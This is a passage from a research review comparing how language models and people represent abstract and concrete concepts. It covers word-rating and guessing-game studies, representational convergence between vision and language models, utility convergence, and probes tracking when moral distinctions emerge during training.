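The guessing game also included 119 concrete words. It is the most direct comparison of abstract and concrete concepts in this group of experiments because the models, the game and the categories were the same for both kinds of words.

All 21 models matched people better on the concrete words than on the abstract ones. The average correlation was about 0.43 for concrete words and 0.24 for abstract ones. The difference was small for some models, such as Gemma 3 12B (0.39 and 0.35), and large for others, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.53 and 0.17). On the concrete words, the models agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other.

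The gap between models and people is better described as larger for abstract concepts than as specific to them. Even on concrete words, the best model score was 0.53, far below the human ceiling of 0.92 or 0.97 (the paper gives both figures). Chlapanis and colleagues, however, take the results as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

### One person and thirty people

The ceilings of 0.91 and above are correlations between one group of people and another, so they don't show how well individuals agree. About 30 people described each word in the guessing game. If two groups of 30 correlate at 0.91, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.25 between two individuals.

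On abstract words, a typical person would then correlate with the group average at about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 and the average model's 0.24 are below this, but much closer to it than to 0.91. On concrete words, the same calculation gives a typical person about 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which ceiling is right, and the average model scores 0.43. So the average model reaches about half of a typical person's score on abstract words, and about 85% or 60% of it on concrete ones.

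Even this comparison slightly favors the models, because each model's score comes from ten runs, which removes much of the random variation that remains in one person's five clues. A person who played the game ten times would probably get closer to the group average than 0.48.

However, ten runs of a model vary less than ten people do. If a model always gives the same clues for "loyalty", its percentages can only be multiples of 20, while 30 people with different experiences of loyalty produce more gradual percentages. More runs wouldn't fix this. In the property task, increasing the runs of one small model from 10 to 100 raised its score only from 0.31 to 0.32. So some of the gap may come from a single model's lack of variety rather than from a strange concept of loyalty.

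### Ratings of morality, emotion and colour

A model that doesn't mention feelings when it describes guilt may still represent guilt as a feeling. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues had the 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions. For each noun, the models rated their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7.

Agreement with people was far higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. The paper gives a human ceiling of 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models are either fairly close to the ceiling or practically at it. The lower figure may come from comparing half-sized groups of people, since the Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation of 0.78 between half-sized groups into 0.88 for full-sized ones. If so, Sonnet is still a little over 0.1 below the ceiling.

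The researchers combine the 14 dimensions into five scores. Colour is part of the sensory score, along with taste or smell, touch, visual form and sound. Morality is part of the internal score, along with emotion, thought and polarity (how positive or negative a word is).

| Model | Sensory | Internal | Social | Motor | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
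| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The small models rated words' links to emotion and morality much as people did, but their sensory ratings were useless. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 on the internal dimensions and slightly below zero on the sensory ones. In these two families, larger models improved mainly on the sensory dimensions. We would expect the opposite if models learned about morality and emotion only after learning about the physical world.

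A negative correlation is odd, though, because it means that the model tended to give higher sensory ratings to words that people rated lower. Perhaps the small models misinterpreted what it means to "relate" a word to colour, in which case the scores would underestimate how well they represent colour.

The large models' sensory scores, by contrast, may be inflated, because the 751 nouns differ widely in concreteness. A model can score well on all five sensory dimensions largely by separating nouns that people relate to the senses, such as "apple", from nouns that they don't, such as "theory", even if it can't correctly rank "apple" and "brick" by how strongly people relate them to colour.

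The internal score averages four dimensions, so a model could be weaker on morality than on emotion without its score showing this. The morality rating also measures only whether a word has to do with morality, so "murder" and "charity" should both get high ratings. The result therefore shows that models can identify which words concern morality, but a model could match people's ratings perfectly and still judge particular acts quite differently from them.

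Most of the large models scored lowest on magnitude (space, quantity and time) and motion. Motion scores were especially erratic, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.12 and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B at 0.69. The magnitude task was to say how far words such as "crowd" or "debt" relate to quantity, which is vaguer than counting, so the low scores don't mean that the models have a poor concept of number.

### Features inside two models

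Chlapanis and colleagues then used SAEs to look for these dimensions in two small Gemma 3 models. They had another model write riddle-like sentences for 426 nouns, each ending just before the noun. In one, friends jump out of the dark on your birthday, and the missing word is "surprise". The researchers recorded which features were active at that point and kept those that responded to at least five nouns of one kind, such as social nouns.

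They then measured how strongly the features responded to each of the 751 nouns when the model was about to describe it. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

Picking the best of many features always makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but with 751 nouns, the best of several thousand unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.15 by chance. The correlations are real, but it is less clear what the features represent. Among the examples the researchers describe, a feature for the social dimension responds mostly to family relationships, one for the senses responds mostly to food, and one for time responds mostly to advantages and setbacks.

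When the researchers forced a feature to stay highly active, the smaller model's descriptions changed as expected. The internal feature increased the share of internal properties by 9.4%, the social feature increased the share of social ones by 14.7%, and the sensory and motor features increased the sensorimotor share by about 5%. The features can therefore influence what the model writes about a word, but turning one up makes the model mention feelings more often in general, whereas matching people's descriptions requires mentioning them for the right words. The researchers treat this steering as a check on their labels, not a way to close the gap with people's descriptions.

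### Why the results differ

In a rating task, the prompt mentions emotion and the model only has to judge how closely guilt is connected with it, but in a free description the model has to introduce emotion itself. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore explain the contrast between 0.76 and 0.37 by saying that models have the information but don't use it as people do. The features inside Gemma support this explanation, since they are active as the model begins its description.

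The contrast may also arise because the two tasks used different words. The rating task mixed concrete and abstract nouns, so a model could score higher by distinguishing them, while the property task used only abstract nouns. Calculating the rating correlations for the abstract nouns alone would show how much of the difference this explains. If the scores for emotion and morality stayed near 0.75, the researchers' explanation would be much stronger.

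The sensory results also seem to conflict. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models matched people less well on the senses than on arousal and similar dimensions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensory score is the highest of the five. The models' age and size probably explain much of this, because GPT-3.5 and PaLM are several years older, and the sensory scores of Gemma and Llama rose steeply with size. The human standard also matters, because a model can match the average of many people's ratings very well and still agree with each individual less than individuals agree with each other.

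The guessing game deserves the most weight in judging whether abstract concepts are harder for models, because it changed only the words, and every model did worse on the abstract ones. The trend among the 128 objects is consistent with this. The ratings point the other way, but they compare dimensions instead of words. Both findings could be right if models can identify which words are emotional, social or moral, but their other associations with each word are less like a person's. For example, a model may rate "betrayal" as highly emotional and still describe it with words from spy novels, where a person would mention a particular friend and a sick feeling in the stomach.

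The abstract words may also be harder partly because people agree less about many of them. This seems to matter little for group averages, since the ceilings for the guessing game are 0.91 for abstract words and 0.92 or 0.97 for concrete ones, but it could matter more for individuals.

None of these experiments tested whether models judge a particular act to be fair or harmful, but they suggest that the form of the question will affect such judgments. Asking a model whether a plan could hurt anyone names the concept of harm, just as the rating task names the concept to be rated. If a developer instead asks only for a description of the plan and hopes the model will mention the harm, they are relying on the kind of behaviour in which models resembled people least.

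## Comparing separately trained models

Comparisons between models test whether separately trained networks organise concepts in the same way, even if people organise them differently. Three leading language models, for example, agreed with each other but differed from people when they described abstract words. Most of this research pairs an image model with a language model. Because the two learn from different kinds of input, any agreement between them is harder to dismiss as a result of similar training.

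### The 2024 measurement

Huh and colleagues supported the Platonic hypothesis with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score using each item's 10 nearest neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The trend was much weaker when measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, not just the closest.

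*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from photographs without captions, and OpenLLaMA 3B, a small language model. The score was 0.135, which means that on average between one and two of a picture's ten closest neighbours were also among its caption's ten closest. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

### Scores that rise by chance

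Larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons.

When the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items, CKA and other measures that use all the distances give a positive score even to unrelated networks. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on the number of items and on k, the number of neighbours compared, not on the number of dimensions.

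The other reason is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 comparisons, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model give 3,200. The best of 3,200 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture gets a random one, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They take as a threshold, τ, the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. If the real score s is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

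(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by performance from 0.86 to 0.45, which is much weaker but not negligible. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of items or even the distances between neighbours.

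### A larger pool

In a pool of 1,024 items, the ten closest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some of them may not be very close. If the pool contains only one other car, a picture of a car will have it as a neighbour whatever its colour, make or position. Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the pool to 15 million items. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared only the closest one.

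A simplified example shows why a larger pool makes the test stricter. Suppose that 1% of the items are dogs. An image model and a language model both place every dog closer to the other dogs than to anything else. But the image model arranges the dogs by pose and the language model by breed, and the two orders are unrelated. For a picture of a dog, the expected scores are:

| Items in the pool | Other dogs | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1% of the pool |
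|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

In the small pool, both models list the same ten dogs because there are no others. In the largest, each picks ten out of 10,000 by its own measure of similarity, and the lists rarely overlap. The models are the same in every row, but as the pool grows, the score with k = 10 shifts from measuring whether they agree about dogs in general to measuring whether they agree about which dogs are most alike.

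The real scores followed this pattern. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items as the pool grew, the score stayed roughly constant. They infer that the 2024 measurement captured broad categories, and that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration is the same broad agreement. Even this agreement is partial, since most of the neighbours still differ.

A larger pool makes the test stricter and could lower the score of any two models, so the same test was run on models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same closest neighbour about 60% of the time in every pool up to a million items, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35–45% of the time. Scores for two vision models trained with different methods were also fairly stable. A large pool therefore doesn't make agreement impossible, since these scores fell by half at most, while the score for the image–text pair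 fell by a factor of about 50.

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance in a pool of 15 million, so the two models have something in common, as a defender of the Platonic hypothesis could point out. Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so this overlap is evidence of partial agreement rather than a shared representation.

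Poor captions explain only part of the gap. The researchers had a Gemini model write descriptions of around 500 words for a million of the pictures. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still dropped as the pool grew.

Another comparison used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes such as dog breeds. With each class averaged into a single point, RSA between DINOv2 and the language models was 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 between two vision models. For the order of individual photographs within a class, image–text agreement reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, a smaller shortfall than the nearest-neighbour scores would suggest. There is strong evidence that image and language models organise fine detail differently, but they do share some of it.

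### Whether stronger models still agree more

If networks are approaching one representation of reality, the newest language models should match vision models best. Koepke and colleagues, who examined 55 language models in all, drew trend lines through those from the 2024 study and checked whether the lines predicted the scores of newer models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the lines did worse than guessing the newer models' average score, because agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

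Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the captions were to blame. Many Wikipedia captions are short and leave out most of what the picture shows. For *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, they compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captions. They then correlated each model's agreement with DINOv3 with its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

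| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia (short and noisy) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI (long, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of its length | 0.59 |

The shortened DOCCI captions did nearly as well as the originals, so length alone isn't what matters. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

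The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a trend line fitted to older models predicts newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues tested whether better models score higher across a group that includes older ones. If agreement rises with capability and then levels off, the trend line will fail to predict newer models, but the correlation across the whole group will still be positive. The Wikipedia captions may show this pattern, since Herbst and colleagues found a moderate correlation on the same 1,024 items where Koepke and colleagues found levelling off.

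Herbst and colleagues also worked at the same level of detail, using 1,024 items and ten neighbours throughout, which tests broad categories. Koepke and colleagues accept that the trend exists at that level, at least for the older models, but deny that it extends to fine detail. The dispute is therefore only about whether agreement on broad categories has stopped growing, or just seems to have stopped because the captions are poor. I expect the captions to matter a good deal, but 21 models from a handful of families are not many, and models from one family aren't independent cases. Running the DOCCI comparison in a pool of a million items would show whether good captions help with fine detail too.

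Both groups found that models of the same kind agree far more than models of different kinds. On informative captions, the best image–text pairs in Herbst's comparison scored just above 0.3, higher than some systems trained specifically to match pictures with captions. Pairs of two vision models or two language models scored around 0.5.

### Directions instead of neighbours

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the step from one item to another points the same way in two models. The test first rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as well as possible, using a separate set of items to find the rotation. The directions can match even if the items' positions differ, just as two maps can print a city's station at different places on the page and both show the museum north of it.

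Suppose one model places dog at (1, 2) and cat at (2, 2), while another places dog at (5, 1) and cat at (6, 1). The positions differ, but the step from dog to cat is (1, 0) in both models. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, as here, and 0 when they are at right angles.

Shang and colleagues tested 25 vision models and 19 language models. Their concepts were ImageNet classes, each represented by the average of its members.

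| Pair of models | Positions of concepts | Directions between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.25 | 0.49 |

A cosine of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees, and 0.49 to about 61 degrees. Untrained networks scored close to zero on directions, so the agreement comes from learning.

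The contrast between the two columns is partly a result of the method. The researchers compare positions without removing each model's average position from its vectors, but this average cancels out when they subtract one concept from another. Two models with the same arrangement around different centres would look dissimilar when compared by position but identical when compared by direction. The direction scores are informative by themselves, but the gap between the columns is weaker evidence about what models share than it seems.

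The result is also compatible with Koepke's. Two classes picked at random, such as a bridge and a spaniel, are usually far apart, so the direction between them depends mainly on broad categories. Agreement on the direction between closely related items, such as two spaniels, would be a much harder test, which Shang and colleagues leave to future work.

### What captioned pictures leave out

All these image–text comparisons use pictures that somebody could describe, so they mostly sample visible things, though they can also reveal something about relations between those things. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) altered pictures and captions and measured how well one model's vectors predicted the other's. Turning the pictures grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made little difference, whereas removing the background or the main objects reduced the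 match. Scrambling the words of the captions reduced it considerably when predicting language vectors from vision vectors. This suggests that the networks share more than a list of objects, although scrambled sentences are also unlike anything a language model normally reads. A photograph can show whether a dog is chasing a man or a man is chasing a dog, but it can't show whether the man had a right to be there.

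Abstract words would probably match poorly on such a test even if both networks had learned something about them. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) reports that vision and language models match better on words with more consistent uses in text, and that the match also depends on how much the pictures of a thing vary and how many meanings its name has. Pictures for "justice" might show a courtroom, a statue with scales or a protest, so we should expect a poor match.

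The measure also gives higher scores to things with one obvious picture. When Koepke and colleagues added extra generated captions for each image, or extra images for each caption, the scores fell. They attribute the drop partly to a fault in the measure, which doesn't distinguish real disagreement from the fact that many captions suit one picture. This problem is extreme for abstract concepts, which have no single obvious picture.

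Image–text agreement is also a poor guide to whether networks share concepts of number and logic. On the DOCCI captions, Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between a language model's agreement with DINOv3 and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model can apparently get better at arithmetic without organising captions more like a vision model organises the pictures they describe.

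Ideally, we would compare how well two separately trained models agree on concrete words with how well they agree on abstract ones. Some experiments come close. *Grounded and Well-rounded* (2023) compared models trained on different kinds of input, using the 1,000 most concrete and the 1,000 most abstract words from a set of ratings. But it measured how cleanly each model separates the two groups, not whether two models arrange the abstract words alike. Iaia and colleagues examined the role of concreteness in agreement between models and people, rather than between two models. Neither experiment settles whether separately trained models converge on abstract concepts as readily as on concrete ones.

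Pairs of language models are well suited to this comparison because both models have read about abstract concepts such as justice. Koepke and colleagues found very close agreement on descriptions of visible things. When six language models read the same long descriptions of ImageNet photographs, the models' orderings within each class correlated at 0.94–0.98, even across model families. A comparison of two language models on abstract words alone could therefore use a high standard for agreement.

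### Matching features by topic

SAEs can be used to compare how models represent different topics, including some abstract ones. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar words. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no keyword in common. Then they grouped the remaining features by topic, using words such as "rage" for emotions, and tested whether the two models arranged the features in each group similarly.

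Their main score finds directions in each model's feature space that line up as well as possible and averages the correlations between them. It ranges from 0 to 1. To estimate chance, they shuffled the pairs within each topic. These are the scores for one pair of layers in each pair of models, with the shuffled scores in brackets:

| Topic | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
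| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions scored higher than nature in both pairs, and chance doesn't explain the difference. Subtracting the average shuffled score and rescaling, as in the calibration method but with that average as the threshold, gives emotions 0.80 and 0.55 and nature 0.43 and 0.21. The score for countries in the Gemma pair was not statistically distinguishable from chance, although most countries are more concrete than a concept like alienation.

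Abstract topics align at least as well as the most concrete one here. This is the best evidence of its kind for convergence on abstract concepts, but it isn't strong, because the emotion groups contain only 24 and 35 features. Emotions may also be easy to align because many differ mainly in how pleasant they are, while "nature" could cover anything from rivers to insects. And a feature that responds to the word "rage" may represent the word more than the feeling.

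The method also makes high similarity scores more likely. Typically, about 20% of the feature pairs remained after filtering, so the scores describe the part of each model that was easiest to match. The main score allows the two spaces to be stretched as well as rotated, which RSA does not. For one pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the main score was 0.70 across all topics, while the RSA score was 0.195. The models in each pair are also closely related. For example, the two Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order.

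These comparisons include no category for morality or number. Calendar terms are the closest to number because they form an ordered system, and they did fairly well. Lan and colleagues also cite research that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which come from three different developers. We would expect any competent learner to find a circle, because December is as close to January as June is to July. People's concepts of calendar terms also align unusually well across languages. Fairness has no such system of fixed relations, so we should not expect the same result for it.

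### Preferences that grow more alike

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares models' preferences rather than how they arrange words. It uses a model's choices between outcomes to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. The paper reports that these utilities become more similar across models as the models get larger, and calls this "utility convergence".

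The researchers also tested whether the estimated utilities were consistent with each other, since they would mean little if the choices were arbitrary. A consistent model that assigns a utility of 10 to receiving $100 and 0 to receiving nothing should assign about 5 to an even chance of each. Larger models came closer to this.

But larger models may appear to converge only because their answers are more consistent. Unstable answers make two models look less alike than they are. If the models' underlying preferences correlate at 0.8 regardless of size, two small models whose answers each correlate at 0.4 between repeat tests will appear to correlate with each other at about 0.32, while two large models with a repeat correlation of 0.9 will appear to correlate at 0.72. To rule this out, we would need to compare the agreement between models with each model's agreement with itself.

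Alfour's complaint that models' answers depend on the prompt applies here too, since different wording might produce different utilities. Companies also train their assistants towards similar standards, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, so similar preferences in finished assistants could come from that training. Only tests on base models could show that the preferences come from ordinary text.

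Even real convergence of this kind would be limited evidence about moral concepts. Two models may both prefer that a hospital be built and still disagree about what counts as fair treatment. Their choices in a questionnaire also don't show how they would act.

### Agreement from shared text

Language models from different companies have probably all been trained on text saying that people born under Leo are confident and those born under Virgo are tidy. They will place "Leo" near "confident", and a larger model will do so more reliably. The models will still agree after calibration and with a larger pool of words. They agree because they were trained on the same astrological claims, even though star signs don't summarise anything about people's characters.

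Two models may agree about fairness because they learned from the same writers, not because any capable learner would arrive at that concept. Calibration can't distinguish these explanations, because it removes only the agreement we would expect between unrelated models, and models that learned from the same text are related.

One way models can share text is by training on the same documents, in which case they will share accidents as well as patterns. If two people look at the same record of 500 flips of a fair coin, with 270 heads, both will estimate the probability of heads at 0.54, and we can't judge their error from their perfect agreement. If they had separate records of 500 flips, their estimates would typically differ by about 0.03. Researchers could remove this kind of sharing by training models on separate sets of documents.

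Separate documents may still come from the same culture. Two models trained on different halves of the English-language internet, for example, would both learn about the constellation Leo. To test whether a concept depends on a culture's conventions, researchers would have to train models on text from communities that have influenced each other as little as possible, and there may not be enough such text.

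The objection is weaker against agreement between image and language models, because DINOv2 is trained without captions. It still partly applies, because people choose what to photograph and post, so a model trained on their photographs learns which things they consider worth a picture. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories. Shang and colleagues reply in effect that human labels can't be the whole explanation, because their models had very different training objectives. That answers the worry about labels but doesn't address the choice of photographs.

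The cause of the agreement may not matter for some purposes. If shared text explains it, a developer still has some reason to expect the next language model to have roughly the same concept of harm as the last one, as long as the next model learns from similar text. There is much less reason to expect this if the new model learns mainly from simulated environments or from its own attempts at tasks, where nobody has written down what counts as harm.

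## When abstract concepts appear during training

If networks learn abstract concepts as readily as physical ones, they should learn them about as quickly. Researchers test this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save at intervals during training, because finished models don't show when each concept was learned. In each training step, the model makes predictions about a batch of examples and adjusts its internal numbers slightly. Researchers run the same test on every checkpoint and record the first step at which the model passes. The step they record depends on the pass mark and on how far apart the checkpoints are.

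### Words in models and in children

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) measures when language models learn each of 611 words during training. The words come from a checklist that parents use to report what their young children say. Chang and Bergen trained four small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and tested each at about 200 checkpoints.

Chang and Bergen measured learning by surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gives a word where it occurs. A model that guesses at random among about 30,000 words or parts of words has a surprisal of 14.9 bits. They counted a word as learned when its average surprisal had fallen halfway from this value to the lowest the model reached for that word. For the word "for" in one model, the lowest value was 4.4 bits, so the halfway point was about 9.7 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800.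 Reaching this point shows that the model has begun to predict the word in the right places, not that it understands the word. For children, a word's date of learning is the age at which half of them say it.

Word frequency alone explained 91–94% of the variation in when the models learned words, but only 1% of the variation in when children did. Children learned concrete words earlier than abstract ones. Concreteness had no significant effect on when the models learned words once Chang and Bergen controlled for frequency, word length, sentence length and part of speech.

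The models' first words included "of" and "with", and their last included "giraffe", "zebra" and "popsicle". The children's first words were more often things and sounds, such as "ball", "dog" and "moo", and their last included "beside", "hate" and "if", even though adults say "if" to children very often.

On this checklist, concrete words tend to be rarer in the models' training text (a correlation of −0.64 between concreteness and frequency). The models learned many abstract words early, apparently because those words are common. The checklist is also a poor test for concepts like justice, since the abstract words toddlers say are mostly words like "if" and "above".

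Frequency matters so much partly because of how the models learn. Early in training, their predictions moved towards each word's overall frequency, whatever the context. For "lollipop", one model's predictions became worse than random guessing for a while, because it had learned that the word is rare but not where to expect it. The models then learned which words tend to appear next to each other, and only later used wider context.

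Chang and Bergen attribute children's preference for concrete words to what they see, touch and do. *A Computational Acquisition Model for Multimodal Word Categorization* (2022) similarly takes the absence of this preference in text-only models as a sign that learning from several senses changes the order in which words are acquired. This is plausible, but another difference is that the models were trained on books and Wikipedia articles, which are very unlike what adults say to toddlers.

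Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, object that low surprisal where a word belongs isn't enough to show that a model has learned it, because the model might also assign a word like "justice" a high probability where it doesn't belong. They trained small models from scratch and compared nine measures of word learning, some of which also cover these inappropriate contexts. None gave an order of learning that correlated strongly with children's. Some of the new measures were also harder to predict from simple features such as frequency, so the overwhelming role of frequency in the earlier experiment is partly due to how Chang and Bergen decided when a word had been learned.

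### Moral words and moral sentences

A model can learn when to predict the word "betrayed" without distinguishing betrayal from acceptable behaviour. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for moral distinctions inside OLMo-2 1B, a base model with published checkpoints, by training linear probes to tell apart the two sentences in each matched pair. The experiment used 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000.

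| Distinction | Example of a contrast | First step with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" / "greeted" the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral context | lied to "protect" / "humiliate" her brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

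The accuracies are averages over the model's 16 layers. All four dates fall within about the first 0.6% of the model's training, so moral content is readable very early. But the order of the dates exactly follows the last column, which gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the early date for moral words mainly reflects how quickly the model separates words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted". The order of the last two distinctions is uncertain, because the date for moral context ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split into training and test sets.

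A stricter test used four kinds of moral context, such as a person's motive or the recipient of a gift. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start of training to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, then barely changed. It was 85% in the finished model, compared with 60% for a baseline that used word counts.

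This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on particular words, but it might still rely on how pleasant the words are. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant, and a language model represents that similarity while a word count doesn't. Some pairs count against this explanation. For example, giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is morally better than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word. A baseline that used simple word vectors, such as word2vec's, would be a fairer comparison than word counts.

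Reblitz-Richardson also trained separate probes for six moral concerns, the usual five from Moral Foundations Theory plus liberty. For each concern, probe accuracy had reached 100% in at least one layer by step 3,000. The small differences in timing don't show that a model learns about care before loyalty, because there were only 16 test sentences per concern. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) adds that the geometric relations between these concerns settle early too.

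None of the comparison tasks involved physical categories, such as animals and tools. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns moral vocabulary quickly, but not whether it learns physical vocabulary faster.

### Learning behind a flat curve

Accuracy for moral words was 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. Learning can continue even when accuracy barely changes, because accuracy measures only how many sentences fall on the correct side of a boundary, not how far they are from it.

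Suppose a probe gives every sentence a score and classifies sentences with positive scores as moral and those with negative scores as neutral. At first, moral sentences average +2 and neutral ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. We then add random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the scores.

| Average scores | Standard deviation within each group | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
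|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 1 | 98% | 74% |
| +4 and −4 | 1 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| +1 and −1 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Doubling the distance between the groups barely changes ordinary accuracy but clearly raises accuracy under noise. The last row comes from dividing every number in the second row by four. This leaves the groups just as distinct, but the same amount of noise now lowers accuracy far more.

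Reblitz-Richardson applied this idea to OLMo-2 by adding increasing amounts of noise to the model's activity until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The amount needed rose from 0.5 at step 0 to about 18 at step 4,000. It was still about 18 at step 10,000, but had fallen to 4.7 by step 36,000. This looks like a large loss of robustness after accuracy had levelled off.

However, most of this change came from the size of the numbers, as in the last row of the example. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's activity, the amount needed was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson's later paper still says the experiment shows that moral encoding grows more robust throughout training, but the corrected figures don't support this. For moral context, the corrected figure rose from 4.1 to 5.9, which Reblitz-Richardson treats as flat. Uncorrected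 robustness kept rising in OLMo-3 7B, a larger model, but the size of the numbers could also explain this.

The noise test gave somewhat better evidence in another experiment. Reblitz-Richardson took the model at step 1,000 and trained copies of it on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. The probes' best accuracy was 74–75% for all three. After correction for size, the copy trained on moral statements tolerated less noise (1.37) than the other two (1.75 and 1.87). The copies therefore seem to differ in a way that accuracy did not show, but the evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the statements and the stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

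Researchers can also follow individual features through training. Features from SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint are hard to match, because SAEs with different random starting points learn partly different features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting a single set of features to all the checkpoints at once. Each feature has its own vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature can affect the model's predictions at that point.

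With a similar method, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features in Pythia models changed from detecting particular words to detecting grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so it is better evidence than the noise test on OLMo-2 that models can keep learning when their scores stop improving. However, the finding concerns grammar rather than concepts like fairness.

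### Squares, circles and the speed of learning

A theory of a much simpler network helps explain why some distinctions take longer to learn than others. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) consider a network that learns from red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in equal numbers. The network has two layers and only multiplies and adds, so one can calculate exactly how it learns.

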